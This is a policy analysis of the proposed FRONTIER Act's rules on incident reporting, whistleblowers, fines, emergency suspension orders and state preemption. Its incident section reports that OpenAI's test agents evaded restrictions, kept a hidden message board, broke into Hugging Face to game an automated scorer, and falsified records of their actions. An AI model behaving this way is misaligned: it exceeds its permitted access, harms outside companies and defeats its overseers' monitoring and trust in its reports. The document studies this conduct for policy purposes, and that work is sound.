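The government could check the private auditors' work by having a small team repeat a few important tests at each developer every year. The team would need enough experts to do those tests well, but far fewer than the government would need to replace the IVOs.

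## Reporting incidents and risks from models used inside companies

A compliance auditor would report once a year and an IVO perhaps only twice. Between those reports, the FRONTIER Act relies mainly on developers to tell the government when something goes wrong. Every frontier developer would have to report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to report regularly on the risks of using their own models inside the company.

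### Four kinds of incident

The U.S. House of Representatives text lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized changes to them or copying of them.
2. Harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model.
4. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior" does not count.

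California's SB 53 has similar categories. But that law counts the theft of weights or a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The bill drops this condition. If a thief copied the weights of a model from Cedar, the invented company in the top tier, Cedar would have to report the theft even if no one had yet used the model to cause harm.

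The first category may now be too broad. It would require a report if an engineer opened a file of model weights without permission, even by mistake.

A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to the Under Secretary after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. SB 53 also allows 24 hours in urgent cases but 15 days in others, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

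The 72-hour rule applies "except as provided in" the 24-hour rule. Read literally, this means a developer with the most urgent kind of incident could call the police and never tell the Under Secretary. The sponsors probably wanted developers to do both, and a committee could easily make that clear.

The report must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies and state whether it involved internal use. The Under Secretary can require more information by regulation. Developers can amend their reports, which makes the short deadline more reasonable because a company may need weeks to work out what happened.

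### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking many steps on its own. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had reduced their safeguards for the test, but it had not authorized them to attack another company.

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

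| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents start leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, despite OpenAI's restrictions. An internal team notices some of this late in the month |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage in an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, which clears the agents' messages. Agents in a new round of tests set up another message board |
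| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13–19 July | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

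Most of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents looked for a way to cheat and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI found that this did not affect their scores, because its scorer did not run the check they were trying to fool.

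The outside researchers had only six days on OpenAI's premises and looked mostly at events from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine how OpenAI had responded, so the account of what its staff knew in May and June comes from the company itself.

### Would OpenAI have had to report it?

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. A California emergency services official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

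Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack as a loss of control. The other three categories fit less well.

**Access to weights.** The agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster and reached stored credentials. This would fall into the category only if they also accessed, changed or copied a frontier model's weights. It would then count even though the intruder was OpenAI's own model, because the bill does not limit the category to human intruders.

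**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The bill lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one way a catastrophe could occur. The agents took limited private data and some credentials from Hugging Face, which falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The government could argue that the risk of a much worse attack had materialized, but a court would more naturally take the phrase to mean that the catastrophe itself had happened.

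The bill does not define "loss of control." In the ordinary sense, OpenAI lost control of agents that got around its restrictions and attacked another company for days without its knowledge. The bill drops California's requirement of death or injury, which suggests that a loss of control can count even if nobody is hurt. But OpenAI could reply that it stopped the tests once it noticed the problem. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the main research model. If "loss of control" means that a developer cannot shut a model down, the attack would not qualify.

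Many agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Whenever they saw an agent explain its reasons, it was trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The scorer was OpenAI's, so this might count as deception against the developer, but it is unclear whether a program that grades a test is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring".

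The exclusion for evaluations probably would not help OpenAI here. It covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of this kind, and OpenAI's test measured hacking. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test encourages a model to get around controls, but that argument would be harder to make about an attack on another company.

A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a much wider exclusion. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A company could argue that this excluded the whole incident, because the agents were taking a test when they attacked.

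Congress should define "loss of control", because the definition could determine whether the Under Secretary receives a few reports a year or a great many. METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If every escape from a test environment counted, serious cases could get lost among minor ones. One reasonable definition would cover a model that evades its developer's restrictions and then gains access to systems outside the company, whether or not the developer can still shut it down.

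### When the 72 hours would have started

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. If the reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, its report would have been due on 23 July, by which time it had already told the public.

Starting the reporting period earlier would have made more difference. OpenAI opened its security incident on 5 July. If it knew enough by then to suspect a loss of control, its report would have been due on 8 July, two days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

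The reporting period might even have started in late May, when an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. A report then could have warned the government roughly six weeks before the attack. But the people who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, and the bill does not specify whose knowledge counts. Courts often treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs, though OpenAI could argue that no single person had enough information to recognize an incident.

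A company with poor internal communication might get more time to report an incident than a well-run one. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem through the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which must cover how a developer identifies incidents. These requirements could include having staff report any escape from a test environment to a named senior official.

### Who would see the reports

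In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, called an AI system's escape that week "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill would bring such incidents to the government's attention, but not necessarily the public's, because incident reports would be confidential. The Under Secretary would have to restrict them to staff with a specific need to see them.

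State attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports, and those who did could also sue developers for violations. As written, the bill would give them everything submitted through its reporting channels, including large developers' reports on internal use.

Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially. This would help victims of an attack, such as Hugging Face, as well as a developer's own staff. But the Under Secretary is only required to review reports from developers and may ignore the rest.

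The bill exempts IVO reports from freedom-of-information requests but has no similar exemption for incident reports, so it is less clear whether a journalist could get those. Existing exemptions for confidential business information would probably protect much of their contents. Still, a developer that feared disclosure might write a vaguer report, so Congress should specify whether incident reports are exempt.

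Starting by 1 January 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the president a yearly report of anonymized, combined information on incidents. The report would have to leave out anything that could compromise trade secrets, security or a developer's safeguards. With about five companies in the top tier, it would be hard to describe an attack like the one on Hugging Face without revealing which company was responsible. The Under Secretary might therefore report little more than a count of incidents, and the report might not become public.

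The public depends on companies to volunteer this information. Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed other cases in which agents acted without authorization, and SB 53 did not cover those either, according to Mission Local. The bill could require developers to publish a short account of each serious incident once they have fixed the weaknesses involved.

Someone also needs to find out why an incident happened. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. The Under Secretary could order an IVO assessment of a very large developer, with a legal right of access. Wijk and colleagues, by contrast, had to agree on the scope of their work with OpenAI. The bill provides no equivalent for smaller developers.

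### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack, so the bill's public model reports would not have covered it.

Companies can also rely heavily on models they do not plan to release. Anthropic used an unreleased model it called Model 2 for coding, generating data and agentic work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Such a model can help build its successors, so a flaw in one could affect the next. Someone could also steal the model, or it could escape, as OpenAI's agents did.

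The gap between public and internal models may be growing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Its more than two dozen sources described models that were hard to control even in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. These are accounts of private debates rather than test results, but the Hugging Face attack shows that a model kept inside a company can still cause harm.

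Section 4(g) would require large developers to send the Under Secretary a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. The summaries would be due at least every three months, unless the Under Secretary agreed to another reasonable schedule. SB 53 already requires similar reports every three months.

The bill does not specify what the summary must contain. Cedar could describe its risks in two paragraphs without naming its most capable model, stating how many agents were running, or explaining what they could access. The Under Secretary may set formats and procedures for these reports, and could use that power to require a standard list of facts. But a company might object that a rule on format cannot require it to cover new subjects.

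The Act also leaves unclear whether training counts as internal use. Its section on emergency orders lists "development, deployment, or internal use" separately, which suggests that training is part of development. This matters because OpenAI's agents first got around their restrictions during training. The reporting system must accept reports on any catastrophic risk from a large developer's models, but the regular summaries have to cover only internal use.

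Even a clear reporting duty might not have revealed the problem at OpenAI, because the people writing any summary the company sent on 30 June might not have known what the internal team saw in May. With a three-month schedule, a company could also use a much more capable model for weeks before telling the government. The bill could require developers to notify the Under Secretary when they start using such a model, rather than wait for the next summary.

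IVOs would provide a second source of information about the top tier, but middle-tier companies would mostly report on themselves.

### Missing protection for whistleblowers

All of these reports depend on what a company notices and chooses to tell the government. Employees may know more, as the internal team at OpenAI did in May. An employee could use the public reporting channel, but no section of the bill protects them from being fired for it. The channel is also meant for incidents that have already happened, so a warning about a future danger might not qualify.

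According to Bullock, Section 113 of the June draft protected employees from retaliation only if they reported a violation of federal law. Bullock considered this limit a serious defect and thought the section would add little, because state laws, including California's, already protect such reports.

Bullock's preferred model is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act from Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. It would also protect employees who tell an appropriate government agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. Section 113 was therefore a weaker version of Grassley's proposal. Trahan's office had signaled it might be willing to improve the section, but the sponsors left it out of the bill.

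| | June draft, section 113 | Grassley's bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a violation of federal law | Protected | Protected | No protection in the bill |
| Warning about a serious danger that breaks no law | Not protected | Protected | No protection in the bill |

Bullock argues that companies could create serious risks through legal AI development, and that the government should know about them. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a similar point in a 2024 open letter. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall the employees' complaint that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

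Some of those risks would involve illegal conduct under the FRONTIER Act, because a developer would violate federal law if it broke its own framework or failed to report an incident. A provision like section 113 would therefore be more useful alongside the bill than it would be today, but it would still leave a large gap. Suppose an engineer at Cedar sees that an internal model can probably escape its test environment. Cedar's framework allows the company to keep using the model, and no incident has happened yet. Cedar has broken no rule, so section 113 would not protect the engineer if they warned the government, though Grassley's bill probably would.

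California's law protects whistleblowers only if their work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who discovered a danger while maintaining servers might not qualify.

The main objection to protecting warnings about lawful conduct is that employees can disagree about what is dangerous. A company might have to let an employee share its secrets because of a mistaken fear, or might hesitate to dismiss a poor employee who had raised such a fear. Grassley's bill limits this problem by requiring that the danger be substantial and specific and that the disclosure go to an appropriate agency. Those limits seem reasonable, especially because the government would otherwise hear about many internal models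 only from the companies that built them.

Grassley introduced an AI whistleblower bill in the Senate in May 2025. Congress had still not passed federal protection for AI whistleblowers on 20 August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged it to strengthen the proposals it was considering. Congress could pass Grassley's bill separately or add its protections to the FRONTIER Act.

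## Penalties and emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General could sue a developer that broke the rules and ask a court to fine it. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even if its developer had followed the rules.

### Fines and lawsuits

The Under Secretary would write the rules but could not fine anyone for breaking them. Under sections 4 and 5 of the U.S. House text, the Attorney General would have to sue, and a court could then fine the developer up to $1 million per violation. Each day a violation continued would count as another violation. The court could also issue an injunction ordering the developer to comply. The bill sets no criteria for choosing a fine below the maximum, such as whether the developer acted deliberately.

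State attorneys general who opted in to receive reports could bring the same kinds of suit. They would normally have to notify the federal government first, and the U.S. Attorney General could then join the state's case or override it with a federal suit. While a federal suit was open, no state could file a new suit against the same developer over the same violation. A state case already under way would pause, and could restart only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An Attorney General friendly to a company could therefore sue it and accept a small fine in a binding settlement, which would prevent states from pursuing the same violation.

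A large developer that failed to register, gave false information or did not pay its fee would face a much smaller fine of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a full year. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop the developer from working on frontier models until it registered, which would worry a company far more than the fine.

### How much the fines would hurt

A year-long violation could cost a developer up to $365 million. The table compares that amount with the yearly revenue of four companies. Alder and Cedar are the invented companies from earlier examples, and the Anthropic figure is twice its revenue for the first half of 2026.

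| Company | Yearly revenue | Maximum fine for one year-long violation, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Alder (middle tier) | $133 million | 274% |
| A company just inside the top tier | $1.7 billion | 22% |
| Cedar (top tier) | $10 billion | 3.7% |
| Anthropic | $32.6 billion | 1.1% |

The maximum penalty is the same for every developer, so it could ruin Alder but would barely affect the companies with the most powerful models. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in early 2026, or $1 million roughly every 16 minutes. The European Union's AI Act avoids this problem by letting regulators fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

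It is also unclear how long some violations last. If Alder promised a test by outside biologists but released a model without it, the violation might end on the day of release or continue until Alder ran the test. If it ended that day, a court could impose a penalty of at most $1 million. By comparison, a company of Anthropic's size that earned 5% more by launching a model two weeks early would take in about $63 million of extra revenue.

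A developer that broke several duties at once could face several fines, and one that defied an injunction would be in contempt of court. But a maximum fine based on revenue would deter the largest companies much more effectively.

### What the Secretary could suspend

Section 8 would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The power would cover all three tiers and take effect as soon as the bill became law, about a year before the first safety frameworks were due.

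An order could be narrow. Suppose tests show that Cedar's model will help users make a biological weapon, and Cedar refuses to restrict its biology features. The Secretary could suspend only those features, limit them to approved laboratories, or suspend them until Cedar's filter met a stated standard. The order would have to describe the danger, give a timetable for compliance and state the conditions for lifting it. If Cedar could fix the problem, the order would also have to explain how.

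An order suspending a model would automatically cover modified versions of it, such as fine-tuned or compressed ones, and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. Without this rule, a developer could use the suspended model to train a near copy under another name. But companies also use their models to produce training data for quite different successors, so a single order could disrupt much of a developer's research unless the Secretary chose to narrow it.

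The Secretary would first have to find that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of a disaster, so a model that might cause a disaster in two years could qualify because the risk exists today. A court might instead hold that the disaster itself must be close, as "imminent" ordinarily means.

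The first reading would let the Secretary suspend almost any model with a serious weakness, without having to weigh the model's benefits as an IVO must. Under the second, the Secretary might have to wait until an attack was nearly under way. Congress could instead allow an emergency order only if the harm might plausibly happen before the developer could fix the problem. That test would fit the purpose of an emergency power better than either reading.

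The finding must be in writing and include its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must also include a technical assessment that applies them. A Secretary who hasn't published methods doesn't have to do the assessment, so the bill should require the Secretary to publish them.

### From a provisional order to a final one

The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Before issuing the order, the Secretary would have to notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. The bill does not specify how much time the developer must get. If the danger left no time for these steps, the Secretary could issue the order at once, explain the decision in writing and let the developer fix the problem afterwards.

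The table shows how a case against Cedar might proceed if both sides used nearly all the time available.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order on Cedar, and it takes effect immediately |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to four congressional committees |
| 10 | Cedar requests an expedited hearing, on the last day it can do so |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
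| 42 | The Secretary makes the full finding and issues a final order, which replaces the provisional one |
| 45 | The provisional order would have lapsed by now without a final order |
| 132 | The final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary has renewed it |

At the hearing, Cedar could see all the information the Secretary had relied on, and the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. But the Secretary could appoint the hearing officer and would remain responsible for the decision.

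The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives a provisional order's duration as 45 days, but the order can end sooner because it also lapses seven days after the hearing decision. If Cedar applied on day 1 and the Secretary decided on day 20, the provisional order would end on day 27 unless a final order had replaced it.

The Secretary could issue a final order only while the provisional one was in force and only after deciding any hearing request. If the Secretary missed the deadline, Cedar could resume using the model. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order against substantially the same activity unless the facts had materially changed.

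The Secretary could renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. Cedar could apply to have an order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary would have to lift the order as soon as Cedar met the stated conditions or the imminent risk had passed.

The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. The public might therefore learn about a 45-day suspension only from the company or from a committee that had received the order.

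### Challenging an order in court

Cedar could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The order would stay in force unless the court decided otherwise. The court could overturn it if it was unlawful or "arbitrary" or "capricious". The last two terms usually mean the agency ignored important evidence or gave no sensible reason. Cedar could then appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

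No court could review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary let a provisional order against Cedar lapse after 45 days, a court might never decide whether the evidence had justified it.

The constitutional exception may also be narrow. It preserves claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's "structure or authority", violates the Constitution. It does not clearly preserve other constitutional claims Cedar might bring, such as that a valid law was being used to punish it for criticizing the president. However, courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred constitutional claims altogether.

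The penalties for defying an order are much heavier than the ordinary ones. The developer could be liable for up to $10 million per violation per day, which is only about a ninth of what Anthropic earned each day in early 2026. But anyone who willfully broke an order, or directed someone else to, could also go to prison for up to ten years. An executive could not defend a violation by arguing that a final order was invalid, because the bill allows that argument only in a direct challenge to the order.

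### The Fable 5 shutdown

The government has already used an export law to force a leading model offline. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against hacking. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to stop giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

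The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made a cyber weapon possible. Sacks also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

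The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and an expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used the Act's power over emerging technologies. Other experts doubted that the law applied, because Anthropic does not send its models abroad and customers use them remotely. As Rozenshtein points out, the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought the existing law did not cover it.

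The department had often used private letters to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this letter unprecedented. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog noted that Lutnick did not explain what those users could do with them.

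Many people suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models. A senior official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The government's concern may also have gone beyond Anthropic, since OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request later that month (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

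On 18 June, Obernolte, Franklin and two Democrats asked Lutnick about the department's legal authority, technical evaluation and conditions for restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026)). Eight days later, Lutnick allowed a list of organizations to use Mythos 5 again (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

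Sobhan reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

### Why section 8 would be the only route

Few people defended how the government handled the shutdown, and even some who thought the danger might be real did not. Bullock argued that even if the decision was justified, the government had improvised with powers designed for other purposes and given Anthropic no due process. Trahan's spokesperson said the episode showed that Congress had to act urgently, whether the government had acted for political reasons or because of a real threat (*White House's Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate*, 2026).

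The bill would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed for this purpose under another law would be unenforceable, and the developer could go straight to court to block it. This would stop the government from avoiding section 8's hearings and time limits by using a law without them.

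But the clause might not have stopped the order against Anthropic. It applies only when the government acts "in whole or in substantial part" because of imminent catastrophic risk, and Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. A future Secretary could send the same letter under the same export law. The developer would then have to persuade a court that the real reason was a catastrophic risk, perhaps by citing officials' statements about cyber weapons.

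Congress could close this gap by requiring the same notice, hearing and time limits for any federal order that in practice shuts down a frontier model for Americans. The government could still use export controls to stop a company from selling model weights to a foreign army.

The clause also has a drawback. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, points out that several agencies would respond to a rogue model. The FBI would investigate and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would help defend the model's targets, but only the Commerce Department could act against the model on this ground. The bill does not explain how the agencies should coordinate. They could agree on a procedure in advance, but the bill does not require them to.

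### The risk of political misuse

Section 8 would have given Anthropic much more protection than it had in June. Lutnick would have had to describe the danger, share the evidence, state the conditions for lifting the order and inform Congress within three days. But the bill might have weakened Anthropic's best argument, which was that other public models could find the same flaws. Under the bill, information does not count as publicly available merely because another foundation model can provide it.

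The shutdown lasted 19 days. If Lutnick had used a provisional order, the shutdown could have ended before the deadline for a hearing decision and before any court could consider the evidence.

The most serious weakness in the safeguards is that, during the first 45 days, everyone with a formal role in the decision would answer to the Secretary, whom the president can fire at will. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and must consult that official, but does not need the official's agreement. Even a short suspension could do great harm if it came just after a launch or just before a company sold shares to the public. In early 2026, Anthropic was taking in revenue at a rate of about $4 billion every 45 days, though suspending one model would cost it only part of that.

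A few days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Rozenshtein recounts that Amodei wanted the decision to rest on a third party's assessment and to include protection against political favoritism. Section 8 has several such protections but does not require an outside assessment.

The usual argument for delaying court review is that a judge who misunderstood the technical evidence could allow a dangerous model to be released. Congress could reduce that risk without barring review for 45 days. The law could keep the order in force but require a judge to decide within two weeks whether the Secretary had credible evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk. It could also require the Secretary to obtain an opinion from an IVO or a panel of experts before issuing a final order.

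### The risk that the power is too narrow or too slow

A provisional order could take effect the same day the Secretary learned of a danger, so the procedure is fast enough. The government is more likely to be slow to learn of the danger. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until at least a week after they broke in, so the Secretary could not have known to order a suspension before then.

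The bill requires only IVOs to alert the Secretary directly, within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this requirement would cover only about five companies, and that nothing would oblige the Secretary to respond. There might also be no IVO reports until 2029. Until then, the Secretary would depend mainly on incident reports, which go to the Under Secretary, who wouldn't have to pass on the urgent ones. The bill also gives neither official a general power to demand documents from a developer. Congress could fix both problems without changing the emergency power.

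An order might also come too late to work. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly worked with them to break it. If Cedar had already published its model's weights, strangers who had downloaded them could keep using the model. Someone who had stolen the weights could also keep using it. The Secretary would have to act before an open-weight model was released.

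The FRONTIER Act does not clearly require developers to be able to shut down their models. The rival AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep that ability and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Fines under the rival bill could reach $20 million per violation, according to Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

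The shutdown requirement would fit well with section 8, but the Homeland Security power would conflict with it, because the FRONTIER Act would bar any other federal shutdown on this ground unless the law authorizing it expressly referred to section 8. If Congress passed both bills as written, a developer could argue that a Homeland Security order was unenforceable when the government needed to act quickly. Congress could avoid the conflict by adding only the shutdown requirement to the FRONTIER Act.

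Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wants to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such rules could, for example, require developers to isolate a model during hacking tests and watch for escape attempts. They would have been more useful in the Hugging Face case than a suspension order, because they would have applied before the attack began.

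## What states could no longer require

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would permanently stop states and cities from imposing certain duties on AI developers, but it does not make clear whether existing state laws would remain in force.

### The three state laws

The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets of section 9. Bullock says their transparency provisions are substantially identical. The table compares the main duties in the three laws with the bill's.

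| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | What the bill would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Federal minimum requirements for the contents |
| Publish a report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | One federal office to receive the reports |
| Hire an outside auditor | No | No | Yes | Little beyond the Illinois duty |
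| Retain a licensed IVO | No | No | No | A new duty for very large developers |

The bill's compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. Bullock quotes the Illinois requirements that audits follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and that auditors have "demonstrated competence". Section 4(c) of the bill uses nearly the same words.

The bill's largest additions are the IVOs, the emergency orders and a federal agency that can write detailed rules. The Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write such rules, so auditors there would have only the statute's general wording to follow. New York's Department of Financial Services has some rulemaking power, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could oversee Californian software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could.

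The bill lacks whistleblower protections, which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists among the features that all three state laws share.

### Two ways to displace state law

The June draft would have barred any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Development included choosing what to train a model to do, training it, and testing it before release. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, called this "an incredibly broad preemption regime" at a press conference hosted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

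In a list of questions and answers on the draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) described the effect more gently, writing that it would "federalize" the three frontier safety laws and preempt others, such as California's AB 2013 on disclosing training data. In both cases, a state could not have enforced its own law for three years. Where a law was federalized, the state's attorney general could have enforced the federal replacement.

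The draft's reach was uncertain because no existing federal preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating". Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law did rather than how it was worded. His example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, a state rule about deploying chatbots might be preempted if companies could comply only by changing how they trained the chatbots.

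On this reading, the draft would have displaced much more than frontier safety laws. Bullock thought it would almost certainly displace both a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material and Colorado's SB 189, a replacement for the state's law on algorithmic bias.

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act instead bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three subject areas:

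- **Risk transparency:** disclosing how a developer manages catastrophic risks, what its tests for them found, or related facts about its models.
- **Outside auditing:** having outsiders assess a developer's work on catastrophic risks, or obtaining a license or other approval connected with those risks.
- **Incident reporting:** telling a government about safety or security incidents, or about other events that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm.

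States would expressly keep four powers:

- They could apply general laws that do not target AI developers.
- They could regulate the companies and people who deploy or use AI, as long as they imposed no duties on developers over how they develop, train, evaluate or release models.
- They could protect minors from harms caused by AI.
- They could set rules for their own purchase and use of AI.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack could probably continue, because the state's laws on deception and public nuisance apply to every kind of business. A large state might also refuse to buy AI services from any developer that had not passed a strict outside audit, though companies that did not want the state's business could ignore the condition.

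State whistleblower laws would probably survive too. They protect employees who speak out, whereas the bill's transparency area covers only disclosures "by a developer".

### Four test cases

The table applies both texts to four state laws. The audit law is hypothetical.

| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's existing duty to publish a safety framework | Displaced for three years | Depends on the meaning of "new" |
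| A stricter audit law passed next year, after the federal law | Probably displaced for three years | Displaced with no end date |
| A chatbot law protecting minors | Uncertain | Kept |
| California's existing duty to disclose training data | Displaced for three years | Kept |

If Illinois decided next year to assign auditors to developers at random, as researchers did with factories in Gujarat, section 9 would bar the requirement because it would be new by any definition and would concern outside auditing. States therefore could not test random assignment, the main remedy for lenient auditors, which the bill does not adopt either.

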